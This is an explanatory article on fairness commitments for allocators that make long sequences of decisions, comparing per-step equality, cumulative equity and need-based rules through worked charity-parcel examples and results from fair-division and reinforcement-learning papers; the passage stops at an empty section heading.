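# Fairness commitments for agents that make long sequences of allocation decisions

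## What must a fairness commitment for repeated allocation specify?

In repeated allocation, an allocator (a person, office or computer program) makes a long series of decisions about who gets something scarce, such as a charity's food parcels, a clinic's appointments, time on a shared computer or shifts on a rota. The recipients are the people, households or groups who may receive the resource. A fairness commitment is a rule about how the allocator treats recipients, fixed before the decisions begin and stated precisely enough for someone else to check.

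Three rules of this kind are the main candidates. Per-step equality treats recipients equally in each separate decision, by giving them equal shares or, if the resource is indivisible, equal chances. Cumulative equity keeps recipients' totals equal, or in a fixed proportion, over a stated period. A need-based rule gives the resource to whoever is furthest below an adequate level at the time of the decision. The moral case for each rule depends largely on the period over which people are owed equality.

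The rules often call for different choices. Suppose a charity has one parcel to give each day for 12 days and two households to serve. Household A is needier on days 1 to 8, and household B is needier on days 9 to 12. The charity could follow any of four policies. The running gap in the table is the difference between the households' parcel totals at a given moment.

| Policy | Final totals (A–B) | Largest running gap | Days on which the needier household gets the parcel |
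|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every day | 6–6 on average | varies | 6 on average |
| Alternate, A first | 6–6 | 1 | 6 |
| Six days of A, then six of B | 6–6 | 6 | 10 |
| Follow need | 8–4 | 8 | 12 |

The coin gives per-step equality, but it produces an exact 6–6 split in only about 23% of runs, and in about 39% one household gets eight parcels or more. Alternation and the two six-day blocks both achieve cumulative equity over the 12 days. The blocks reach the needier household on four more days than alternation does, but leave B with nothing for the first six days. Following need reaches the needier household every day and gives A twice as many parcels as B. A promise to "share the parcels fairly" does not specify which of these rules the charity should follow.

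### The decision problem and the promise

Researchers usually describe a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) explains the model with a power plant that serves several neighbourhoods. At each step, the state consists of the current price, each neighbourhood's demand, and which neighbourhoods have power. The plant takes an action, such as raising the price or cutting some neighbourhoods off. A reward records the immediate gain or loss, and a set of probabilities governs which state comes next. The policy is the allocator's rule for choosing an action based on what it knows. The horizon is the number of steps over which the commitment is judged, and it may be infinite.

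Even the list of recipients involves a choice. Nashed and colleagues point out that if designers model an area as fewer, larger neighbourhoods, the plant may leave people without power unnecessarily, because it can no longer cut power to smaller areas. A similar problem arises when the recipients are groups. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard called return parity, under which the expected long-term rewards of two demographic groups may differ by no more than a set amount. An allocator could meet that standard even if one member of a group received nearly all of the group's share, so a charity that cares about households has to name households as the recipients.

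A policy becomes a commitment only when the allocator is bound to it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that the decision-maker applies consistently. They want the policy to be settled and recorded before anyone knows the inputs, each decision to be reproducible from the policy and those inputs, and any random input to be beyond the control of interested parties. Without the last condition, a charity that allocates by coin toss could toss in private until its favourite won. Publishing the procedure would not prevent this because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce the results of a lottery program that draws fresh random numbers on every run, even with the full code. They also note that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good one, so the choice of rule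 needs a separate basis.

### What to count

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) states the general problem as choosing an allocation d, within the limits of supply, that maximises W(U(d)). The allocation d lists what each recipient gets, U converts those amounts into utility (how much good they do each recipient), and the welfare function W combines all recipients' utilities into one score.

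The simplest choice for U is to count units, so that a parcel counts the same whoever receives it. U can also multiply the units by a factor for each recipient, since the same amount may do more good in one place than another. If each further unit helps less than the one before, U can rise more slowly as the amount grows. Health planners often count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health during that year. For a mortgage lender, Chen and Hooker suggest the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted probability that the applicant will repay it. An allocator that runs lotteries can also count chances of winning.

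Philosophers call this the index problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Distributive Justice*, even strict equality is a family of principles, because its supporters must still specify how to measure what people have and when it must be equal. Giving everyone an identical bundle (four oranges, six apples, one bike) avoids the need for a measure but leaves nearly everybody worse off than they could be, because people with different tastes would gain by trading.

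For the charity, the choice of U changes the result. Suppose a parcel gives two units of benefit to the needier household that day and one unit to the other. Alternation then gives A 10 units and B 8, even though each household receives six parcels. The six-day blocks give 12 and 10, and following need gives 16 and 8.

### How to compare recipients

Four measures cover most of the literature. Write u₁ to uₙ for the outcomes of n recipients.

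- Sum (utilitarian welfare): u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Minimum (egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare): the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ
- Product (Nash welfare): u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, or the n-th root of that product
- Gini coefficient: the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all ordered pairs of recipients, divided by 2n(u₁ + … + uₙ)

A higher score is better for the first three. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, so lower is better, and 0 means everyone has the same amount.

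The sum of recipients' outcomes does not depend on who gets what. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-user example in which a policy that yields 10 and 0 has a higher sum than one that yields 4 and 4. To exclude such results, they invoke the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, should raise the score. The product of the outcomes meets this test when all outcomes are positive. Rescaling one recipient's outcomes also does not change which policy has the highest product, so the allocator need not decide how to convert one person's units into another's. But if one recipient gets nothing, the product is zero, however well the others do. The Gini coefficient has a different weakness because it shows no inequality when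 everyone has equally little.

Applied to the charity's benefit totals, the measures split.

| Policy | Benefit (A–B) | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 10–8 | 18 | 8 | 80 | 0.06 |
| Six days each | 12–10 | 22 | 10 | 120 | 0.05 |
| Follow need | 16–8 | 24 | 8 | 128 | 0.17 |

Following need is best by sum and by product, while the six-day blocks are best by minimum and by Gini. If the charity had counted parcels instead, the measures would not have conflicted. Every policy hands out 12 parcels, so the sum is always the same, and a 6–6 split is best by the other three measures.

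In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with one another. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) score lotteries over possible swaps by each patient's chance of being included. They prove that one lottery is best by minimum, product and Gini coefficient alike if every acceptable set of swaps serves the same number of patients and a technical condition on which patients can be served together holds. When the number served can vary, these measures can favor different lotteries. In one of their examples, a hospital can carry out either a two-way swap between patients 1 and 2 or a three-way swap among patients 2, 3 and 4. Always choosing the three-way swap gives the highest sum of chances, which is an expected 3 transplants, but leaves patient 1 with no chance at all. Choosing it two-thirds of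 the time gives the highest product and an expected 2.67 transplants. An even split gives the best minimum and Gini coefficient and an expected 2.5 transplants.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, one of the formulas between the sum and the minimum. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and adds them with decreasing weights, so that the worst-off recipient counts most. Nearly equal weights bring it close to the sum and a very heavy first weight brings it close to the minimum, so somebody must still make that choice by setting the weights.

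### When to take the score

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case in which the timing of allocations matters as well as the final totals. Two countries are to receive 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan ships 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B. The other ships 10,000 a month to each throughout. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, B has no vaccine for two months, and people may fall ill in the meantime.

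Their remedy is a fairness scheme with three parts. A status function U takes the history up to a given step and returns a number for each recipient, such as doses received so far. A filter B marks the steps at which assessment takes place. An aggregation function W turns the status lists from those steps into a single score. If t₁, …, tₖ are the marked steps and τₜ is the history up to step t, then the fairness score of a run is

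W(U(τₜ₁), U(τₜ₂), …, U(τₜₖ)).

Long-term fairness depends only on the final status. Periodic fairness is assessed every p steps, and anytime fairness is the case p = 1. Alamdari and colleagues also define bounded fairness, which is assessed whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses.

For the charity, we can define status as parcels received and compare households by the running gap. At the end of day 12, the gap is 0 under alternation, 0 under the six-day blocks and 4 under the policy of following need. The average gap over all 12 days is 0.5, 3 and about 4.8, respectively. Alternation and the blocks therefore have the same long-term score but different anytime scores. The period between checks also matters. Checking the blocks every six days catches their maximum gap of 6, whereas checking every four days gives gaps of 4, 4 and 0.

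W may also let an early disadvantage cancel a later advantage. Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that sums how far each recipient stood above or below the average at each step. Under simple alternation, A is a parcel ahead after every odd day and B is never ahead, so A's leads add up. If the charity reversed the order in every second pair of days (A, B, B, A), the leads would cancel exactly over the 12 days.

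The three rules correspond to different settings of the scheme. For per-step equality, the status is each recipient's share or chance at the current step only, and the filter marks every step. For cumulative equity, the status is each recipient's total since the period began, assessed when the period ends, or more often if the charity also wants to limit the running gap. For a need-based rule, the status must include each household's shortfall, because parcel counts don't show who was short of food on the day.

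Such a score generally depends on the history as well as the present state, so an allocator that uses it needs a fairness memory, a record of past allocations. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things, and that should know who got their favourite last week.

The commitment must also specify when the record begins. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, take two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters, with three new courses to assign. They score fairness as 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest loads divided by the total load. An even split of the new courses scores a perfect 1 if only this semester counts, but 0.67 if the past is included, because the old gap of 5 courses remains. Giving all three courses to the lecturer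 with the lighter record scores 0 on this semester alone, the worst available result, and 0.87 on the whole record, the best available.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that an allocator held to a fairness commitment over a fixed horizon can behave fairly until the last assessed decision and favour some groups afterwards. The proposed solution is to require, with no end date, that groups' rates of favourable decisions be within a set margin of each other at the end of every block of decisions.

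### Fair chances and fair outcomes

When an allocator uses a lottery, people can judge fairness before or after the draw. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) defines a lottery as having a property ex ante if the expected allocation has it, and ex post if every allocation the lottery might produce has it. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, use two small cases to show why neither is enough alone. With one item and two people, someone must go without, but a fair draw gives both the same chance. With two equal items, a draw in which the winner takes both is just as fair ex ante but unfair ex post, because each person could have had one.

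Allocating one item repeatedly amounts to allocating many items. If the charity tosses a single coin on day 1 and gives all 12 parcels to the winner, each household's expected number of parcels is six, but one household always gets all 12 and the other gets none.

Researchers disagree about whether to score an allocator on expected totals or on individual runs. Siddique and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected totals. They hold that averaging the welfare of individual runs cannot guarantee fair treatment, because the welfare function is non-linear. Fan and colleagues average welfare over runs, to avoid calling a policy fair when every run is unfair and only the average is even. For concave functions such as the n-th root of the product, the average over runs can never exceed the score from expected totals. In the parcel case, Fan and colleagues' method works better. By expected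 totals, the single toss, the daily toss and alternation all have a product of 6 × 6 = 36. Averaged over actual runs, the product is 36 for alternation, 33 for the daily toss and 0 for the single toss, which is how most people would rank them.

The ex ante score still has two advantages. It can distinguish a fair draw from favouritism when there is a single indivisible parcel. A score based only on outcomes cannot, because the product is zero whoever gets the parcel. Efficient methods also exist for the Nash welfare of expected totals, whereas Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare is intractable in general.

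A commitment can require fairness both in expectation and in every outcome. Babaioff and colleagues recount a theorem, due to Freeman and colleagues and later to Aziz, for recipients who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. There is always a lottery in which nobody prefers another's expected allocation to their own and every outcome is envy-free up to one good (EF1), meaning that no recipient would prefer another's bundle once some single item is removed from it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) cites a stronger result by Bu and colleagues for recipients who assign every item one of two values. In that case, whichever single item is removed from another's bundle, no envy remains in any outcome. Allowing for one item is harmless when each item is worth little, but it can permit large shortfalls when items are valuable. Babaioff and colleagues construct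 cases in which a lottery of the kind Freeman and Aziz describe leaves one of ten recipients with about a fifth of an equal share.

The charity's parcels are all alike, so it can achieve both kinds of fairness by tossing a coin once to decide which household goes first and then alternating. Before the toss, each household has an even chance of receiving any given day's parcel, and alternating keeps the running gap from exceeding 1. By day 2, everyone knows who is next, so the chances are no longer equal. A commitment to equal chances must therefore specify when the chances are to be equal. Per-step equality, which judges each decision alone, requires them to be equal immediately before each decision, so the charity would have to toss the coin again every day.

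## What does equality at every step guarantee, and what does it miss?

Equal shares and equal chances are the simplest forms of per-step equality. The charity can split each day's rice in half, or toss a coin each day to decide who gets a single parcel.

When recipients want different things, the allocator can instead choose the allocation with the best welfare score that day, such as the highest minimum benefit or the highest product of benefits. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, call this "instantaneous fairness" because the score covers only what recipients get from the current decision. It is the loosest form of per-step equality, since the best allocation available that day may still be unequal.

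Recipients may also have no complaint about unequal chances. In *Honor Among Bandits*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024) study a food bank that receives several types of donation and learns how useful an item was to a pantry only after delivering it. They require that at every step, before the next item arrives, no pantry would prefer another's chances to its own. A draw with equal chances always meets this requirement. A lottery that favours one pantry for vegetables and another for tinned food can also meet it, and does more good if each pantry has more use for the type it is favoured for.

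### What the rule guarantees

In *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items*, Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues (2023) prove that if nobody prefers another's share in any round, nobody prefers another's total at the end, provided that recipients value a bundle at the sum of its items. If A values their own share at least as much as B's in every round, A must also value their own total at least as much as B's. An allocator that can divide everything equally each round therefore achieves cumulative equity without aiming for it. If it can only give recipients equal chances each round, their expected totals are equal, but their actual totals may be far apart.

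Per-step equality is easy to run because the allocator doesn't have to track past allocations for fairness. It also treats newcomers the same as everyone else. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice is the only recipient for ten steps and Bob joins at the eleventh. An allocator that equalises totals might give Bob most of the resources until he caught up, although Alice took nothing from him in those ten steps. Per-step equality treats the two equally from the eleventh step onwards.

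The rule doesn't depend on the number of rounds either. A daily coin toss between two households is equally fair whether the charity closes after 11 days or 12, but the households cannot have equal totals after 11 parcels. Igarashi and colleagues show that whenever the number of rounds is not a multiple of the number of recipients, there are cases in which somebody must end up with less than a proportional share. Per-step equality also has no final assessed day after which the allocator could start to favour someone.

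In the food bank model, requiring fairness at every step rather than only at the end does not reduce the total benefit that can be achieved. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any policy under which nobody expects to envy anyone by the end, there is another policy that uses the same probabilities at every step, satisfies the test each time and produces the same total benefit. But their model assumes that each pantry's average valuation of each type of item stays the same. That assumption fails for the charity's households, because B becomes the needier one on day 9. With the six-day blocks, neither household prefers the other's parcels, and the benefit is 22 units, compared with an average of 18 from tossing a coin every day.

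### How chance pulls totals apart

Each coin toss adds 1 to household A's lead if A wins the parcel and subtracts 1 if B wins. The change has mean 0 and variance 1. Because the tosses are independent, their variances add, so after T tosses the lead has variance T and standard deviation √T. The standard deviation is 10 parcels after 100 tosses and 100 parcels after 10,000.

As a share of everything handed out, the gap shrinks from 10% to 1%. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz show the same effect with coin tosses. The chance that heads make up between 40% and 60% of 10 tosses is 66%, and the chance that they make up between 45% and 55% of 100 tosses is 72%, even though the number of heads tends to stray further from half the total as the tosses continue.

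Which of the two figures matters depends on what is being allocated. A household that is 100 parcels behind after 10,000 has received 4,950 instead of 5,000, which is a small loss if each parcel adds only a little to its food. If each allocation is a hospital appointment, missing 50 is just as serious however many others the household received.

The lead also changes hands less often than most people would guess. According to LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws*, a textbook chapter on random walks, half of all fair sequences have no tie in their second half. Over 100 days of tossing, there is about an even chance that the same household will lead every day from day 51 to day 100.

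*Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, 2026) proposes a measure that reflects both the size of a gap and how long it lasts. It is the sum, over the whole sequence, of the largest envy between any two recipients after each step. For 100 identical parcels and two households, the sum is 50 if the charity alternates and about 536 on average if it tosses a coin each day. The average daily gap is 0.5 parcels with alternation and 5.4 with the coin.

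The gap between any two recipients grows more slowly when there are more recipients. If n recipients have equal chances, an item changes the gap between a given pair only if it goes to one of them, which happens with probability 2/n, so after T items the gap has a standard deviation of √(2T/n). The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) reports a bound on envy of the same order, √(T/n) up to logarithmic factors, for items of varying value, so envy per item tends to zero as T grows.

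But each recipient also gets fewer items, and real programmes may end long before the gap becomes negligible. Procaccia and colleagues cite a data set in which 277 organisations received 1,760 food donations over five months. If a fair draw had decided every donation, the average organisation would have received 6.4, and the difference between any two organisations' totals would have had a standard deviation of 3.6.

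Whether an allocator could do better than the coin depends on what it knows about the items. With identical parcels it plainly can, since alternation keeps the gap at 1 or less. Items of varying value are harder. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, compare several assumptions about where the values come from:

- If an opponent watches every allocation and chooses the next item's values to make envy as large as possible, no method can keep envy below the order of √T.
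- If the opponent has to fix all the values in advance, envy of order √(log T) is achievable, which grows extremely slowly.
- If all values are independent random draws from one distribution, and the allocator sees them before deciding, it can very probably keep the final envy below a constant.

Goldberg and colleagues note that random allocation nearly matches the limit in the first case. An allocator that learns an item's value only after giving it away faces a similar limit, even without an opponent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method in their food bank model can reliably keep envy below √T. They also prove that any policy that passes their per-step test very probably ends with envy of at most √T log T.

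Tossing a coin can be defended on efficiency in a similar way. With n recipients, a fair draw gives each one an expected 1/n of the value they place on all the items together, so no other allocation could give every recipient more than n times as much. That is a weak guarantee, but *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) proves that no method under which envy per item vanishes can guarantee a fraction better than 1/n in the worst case. Drift is therefore a strong objection to tossing coins for identical parcels, but a much weaker one when the allocator cannot foresee what will arrive or how useful it will be.

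### How a fixed rule repeats an advantage

Choosing the allocation with the best welfare score at every step can produce a larger gap between people, because the same person may get a small advantage each time. In Kumar and Yeoh's main example, Alice and Bob share one cake and one donut in every round. Giving Alice the donut and Bob the cake yields benefits of 0.5 for her and 0.3 for him, while the reverse yields 0.2 for her and 0.5 for him.

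An allocator that maximises the minimum benefit gives Alice the donut, because the minimum is then 0.3 rather than 0.2. Nothing changes in the next round, so she gets it again. After 100 rounds Alice has 50 units of benefit and Bob has 30. Choosing another measure would not help, because the sum, the product and the Gini coefficient all favour the same allocation in a single round.

Giving Alice the donut in 60 of the 100 rounds would give each person 38 units. The combined total would fall 5%, from 80 to 76, and the worse-off person would gain 8 units. Maximizing the product of the two people's totals would require a much smaller correction, with Alice getting the donut in 92 rounds, for totals of 47.6 and 31.6.

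The allocator could also keep a per-step rule and use a lottery. In that case, three versions of equality at each step give three different results.

| Rule in each round | Alice's chance of the donut | Expected totals after 100 rounds (Alice–Bob) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum benefit, no lottery | 100% | 50–30 | 80 |
| Highest minimum expected benefit | 60% | 38–38 | 76 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 35–40 | 75 |

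The 60% lottery removes the steady advantage and leaves only chance variation. After 10,000 rounds, the gap has a standard deviation of about 24 units, compared with a gap of exactly 2,000 if Alice always gets the donut. But the lottery fails the test that Procaccia and colleagues use, because Bob also prefers donuts to cake and would rather have Alice's 60% chance than his own 40%. Only equal chances leave neither of them envious, but equal chances give Bob slightly more benefit than Alice because he likes cake more than she does.

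Alice's advantage persists because the valuations never change. Where they vary, a per-step rule can do much better. Halpern and colleagues cite a result for recipients whose values are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Giving each item to whoever values it most, which maximises the sum at each step, will very probably leave nobody envious if the sequence is long enough. The length needed depends on the distribution, and for any length T, some distributions leave envy of order √T.

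### Comparing a decision with earlier ones

So far, every per-step rule has ignored what other people received before. That is a problem even for someone who cares only about the current decision, since a shopper may reasonably object to paying more than an identical customer paid yesterday. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, propose comparing each person's treatment with the past but not with the future. If xₜ is what the recipient at step t gets, with higher values being better, their rule requires

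xₜ ≥ xₛ − K·d for every earlier step s.

The term d measures how much the two recipients differ in relevant respects, and K sets how much difference in treatment those differences can justify. For two people who are alike in those respects, d is 0, so the later one must get at least as much as the earlier one. If a bank lends more to the later applicant, the earlier one was still treated fairly by the standards of the time. Gupta and Kamble compare this with legal precedent, which binds later rulings, and with new laws, which seldom reopen old rulings.

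In *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021) extend the idea to other standards of equal treatment and call it fairness at the time of decision. Suppose an employer must pay women and men the same average salary for a role. If the rule applied to each year separately, both averages could fall or fluctuate as long as they matched. If it compared each average with those of all other years, past and future, pay could never change. Fairness at the time of decision requires women's average in 2022 to be at least as high as men's in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and vice versa, so both averages can rise together but neither can fall.

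Being allowed to improve decisions over time matters most when the allocator is still learning. Gupta and Kamble describe a bank in a new market that does not know whether young or old applicants are likelier to default. If it must treat like applicants alike across all time, it must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount as the first. A bad first guess then reduces the bank's benefit on every similar loan, so its regret (the benefit it loses compared with knowing the best decisions from the start) grows in proportion to T. Under the one-sided rule, the bank can lend everyone a small amount until it has enough evidence, then lend more where the evidence supports it, and its regret per decision shrinks towards zero. If the bank knew the default rates from the start, both rules would allow the same average benefit in the long run.

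This disadvantages early applicants, who get small loans however reliable they are. The bank also has to choose the trial amount carefully. Very small loans rarely default, so the bank learns little from them. But a larger trial amount becomes the minimum the bank must keep lending, even to applicants it later finds to be bad risks.

Salem and colleagues address the same difficulty for decisions such as prices, where an algorithm that goes past the best level cannot go back. Their method approaches that level in cautious steps. For two groups, its regret grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate even without the fairness rule. For more groups, they prove a rate of T^(2/3) and conjecture that √T is possible. These results assume that the allocator's losses follow a smooth curve with a single, well-defined minimum. They report that under weaker assumptions, a ban on going back raises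 the best achievable rate from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

The rule has a further drawback when supply is limited, which the loan and price examples do not show. If a third household joins the charity's daily draw, each household's chance of a parcel falls to a third, which breaks the rule because the first two households each had a chance of a half before. A drop in donations would break the rule for divided shares in the same way. The charity could comply only by giving out less than it has at first and keeping the rest in reserve, which makes little sense with perishable food.

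The rule also doesn't stop the totals from drifting apart. Tossing a fair coin every day gives both households the same chance and fully satisfies the rule, but the running gap still grows as before. The version that Salem and colleagues analyse also permits a fixed difference between groups. If that difference is 0.2 units of benefit per round, Alice can have the donut every time, leaving Bob 20 units behind after 100 rounds.

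## Can an agent keep totals equal, and what does that cost on single days?

Allocating by coin toss can leave one household far behind because each toss ignores the earlier ones. Under cumulative equity, the allocator uses its record of past allocations to choose the next recipient. With two households and identical parcels, alternating is enough. Keeping totals equal is much harder when there are more recipients, when they value items differently, or when nobody knows what will arrive next. Exact equality is then often impossible, so researchers study how close to equal an allocator can keep the totals.

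### Three tests of roughly equal totals

Most of the research uses three tests, each applied to n recipients:

- **EF1:** as before, any envy disappears if one ignores some single item in the other person's bundle.
- **Proportionality up to one good (PROP1):** adding some single item from outside their bundle would bring each recipient up to 1/n of the value they place on all the items.
- **Maximin share:** each recipient gets at least as much as they could secure by dividing the items into n bundles themselves and taking the worst one.

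Suppose three households all value five donations at 6, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 15, so an equal share is 5. The maximin share is 4, because the most even division is 6, 3+2 and 3+1.

| Bundles (A / B / C) | EF1 | PROP1 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3+2 / 3+1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 / 3+2+1 / 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 / 3+3+2 / 1 | no | yes | no |

In the second row, C has half as much as B, but B's lead disappears once C ignores B's best item. In the last row, C has 1 unit out of 15 and still passes PROP1, because adding A's item would bring C to 7. Every allocation that passes EF1 also passes PROP1, so an allocator that cannot guarantee even PROP1 cannot guarantee EF1 either.

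### Per day, overall and up to each day

*Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) considers an allocator that hands out a batch of items every day. The allocator can apply any of these tests to each day's items alone (per day), to all the items at the end (overall), or, at the end of every day, to everything handed out so far (up to each day). Fairness up to each day implies overall fairness, because the last day's test covers all the items. Fairness per day neither implies the other two nor follows from them.

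When the charity has one parcel a day for two households, every policy is EF1 per day, since removing the only parcel leaves nothing to envy. Alternation and the six-day blocks are both EF1 overall, but only alternation is EF1 up to each day. With identical parcels, EF1 up to each day requires that the households' running totals never differ by more than one parcel, and under the blocks they differ by two on day 2.

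Unlike exact envy-freeness, EF1 on every day does not guarantee EF1 overall. If the charity has three identical parcels a day and always gives two to A and one to B, each day's split satisfies EF1, but after 12 days A has 24 parcels and B has 12.

If the same items return every round, the allocator can rotate them. Igarashi and colleagues start from any allocation and have each recipient pass their bundle to the next person after each round. When the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of recipients, everyone has held every bundle equally often, so nobody envies anyone overall. This works even if one bundle contains everything and the others are empty, so overall fairness doesn't guarantee fairness in any single round.

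Igarashi and colleagues show that with two recipients and an even number of rounds, an allocator can also make every round EF1. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. But with two recipients and more than two rounds, sometimes no sequence is envy-free and Pareto optimal overall and also EF1 in every round. An allocator that can choose the number of rounds can achieve envy-freeness and Pareto optimality overall for any number of recipients, with PROP1 in every round if all the items are desirable.

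### Serving whoever has least so far

To keep totals equal, an agent can give each item to whoever has the lowest total, breaking ties in any way. When the items are identical, each recipient goes from the lowest total to one more than that, so the gap between any two people never exceeds 1.

The rule also works for items of different value if everyone agrees on the values. The recipient of each item had no more than anyone else before receiving it, so if others now envy them, removing that item ends the envy. The allocation is therefore EF1 after every item, and the allocator doesn't need to know anything about future items.

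When recipients value items differently, it is unclear who has least. Suppose A rates every parcel at 10 and B rates every parcel at 1. If A gets the first parcel, B needs the next ten to match A's total of 10. But by A's ratings, B's parcels are then worth 100 and A's is worth 10.

Dividing A's ratings by 10 would fix this case. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, Choi, Li and Teh (2026) prove that giving each item to the person with the lowest rescaled total, among those who want it, is EF1 and Pareto optimal after every item. Their proof assumes that everyone who wants an item agrees on its value after rescaling, and that the allocator knows the scaling factors in advance.

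Rescaling does not help when recipients disagree about which items are worth more.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose A gets item 1. The rule then gives item 2 to B, and each now prefers what the other has. If A gets item 3, B values its own bundle at 1 and A's at 2, even without item 3. If B gets item 3, A values its own bundle at 2 and B's at 4, even without item 3. EF1 fails either way. Giving item 2 to A would also have violated EF1, because B would have had nothing while A held two items that B values.

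The allocator could have avoided this by giving item 1 to B and item 2 to A. Each would then have preferred their own item, and item 3 could have gone to either. But the allocator could not have known this when item 1 arrived. If B had received item 1, the next item might have been worth 1 to A and 4 to B, with the same result.

Under stricter fairness tests, an agent can make a mistake just by how it breaks a tie. Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints*, require that removing any one item from the other person's bundle be enough to end envy. In their example, both recipients want the first item and only A wants the second. If A wins the tie for the first item and then gets the second, the allocation fails, because B still envies A when the second item is removed. Their method goes back and gives the first item to B instead. This works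 for a plan on paper, but a charity cannot reassign food that a family has already eaten.

### What an allocator can promise if it knows what is coming

For two recipients, full knowledge of the future is enough. Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, build on a method by He and colleagues that keeps the allocation EF1 after every item:

1. Give the next item to whichever recipient envies the other, or to either if neither does.
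2. If nobody is envious afterwards, make everything allocated so far final and start a new block.
3. If both are envious, exchange their bundles from the current block. Both now prefer what they have, so make the block final.

In the three-item example, each recipient envies the other after item 2, and the exchange produces the allocation that works. Because an exchange changes earlier decisions, the allocator has to finish the procedure before delivering the first item.

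Cookson and colleagues extend this method to daily batches. They divide each day's items into two bundles so that the day's allocation is EF1 whichever recipient gets which bundle. Because the bundles can be swapped without losing EF1 on that day, two recipients can have EF1 both on each day and cumulatively up to each day.

With three or more recipients, even an agent that knows every future item can't always maintain EF1. In a 23-item sequence that He and colleagues constructed for three recipients, every possible allocation breaks EF1 at some point. Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given sequence has an allocation that stays EF1 throughout is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

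Cookson and colleagues show that an agent can always keep two weaker promises, EF1 on each day and PROP1 overall, by planning the order of picks instead of assigning items directly. On each day, nobody gets a second pick until everyone has had a first. The method chooses the daily orders so that early and late picks balance out over the whole period, and recipients take their favourite remaining item on each turn.

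*Temporal Fair Division* (Chen, November 2026) shows that an allocation can satisfy PROP1 after every item, for any number of recipients n. The same allocation gives everyone at least 1/n of their maximin share at every point. It also comes within a factor of 1/(n − 1) of EF1. With three households, each values its own bundle at at least half of what it thinks any other bundle is worth without that bundle's best item.

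Guaranteeing each of n households 1/n of its maximin share is the best possible. Suppose three parcels arrive, each worth 1 to each of three households, followed by two worth 3 each. After the third parcel, each household must have one, or somebody has nothing when each could have had 1. After the fifth, the maximin share is 3, because the three small parcels together make a bundle worth 3. But only two households can receive a large parcel, so the third is left with 1, a third of its maximin share.

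Chen's method for chores also satisfies PROP1 throughout, so nobody's load, leaving out their worst task, ever exceeds 1/n of the total. But chores are harder to share than goods, because with three or more people no fixed approximation to EF1 can be guaranteed. For any ratio, however large, there is a sequence of chores for which every possible rota at some point gives someone more than that multiple of a colleague's load, even without their worst task. A planner can therefore promise each worker a limit on their own load, but not on its ratio to a colleague's.

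Many practical problems are simpler than these worst cases. For a food bank that handles only two kinds of item, such as rice and tins, Choi and colleagues propose giving rice to recipients in the order A, B, C and tins in the order C, B, A, repeating each cycle. When one recipient compares their share with another's, only one kind of item can put the other person ahead, and by at most one item. The allocation is therefore EF1 after every delivery, whatever arrives next.

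Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, study a problem in which everyone gets exactly one item per round from the same set, as when devices share radio channels. The goal is to maximize the worst-off person's total. With two people, some schedule always achieves this after every round, but with three or more, such a schedule may not exist. To approximate the goal, they compute the ideal share of rounds for each matching of people to items, then repeat each matching about that often. The rounding error does not grow with the number of rounds, so it matters less over longer periods.

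### What it can promise if it does not know

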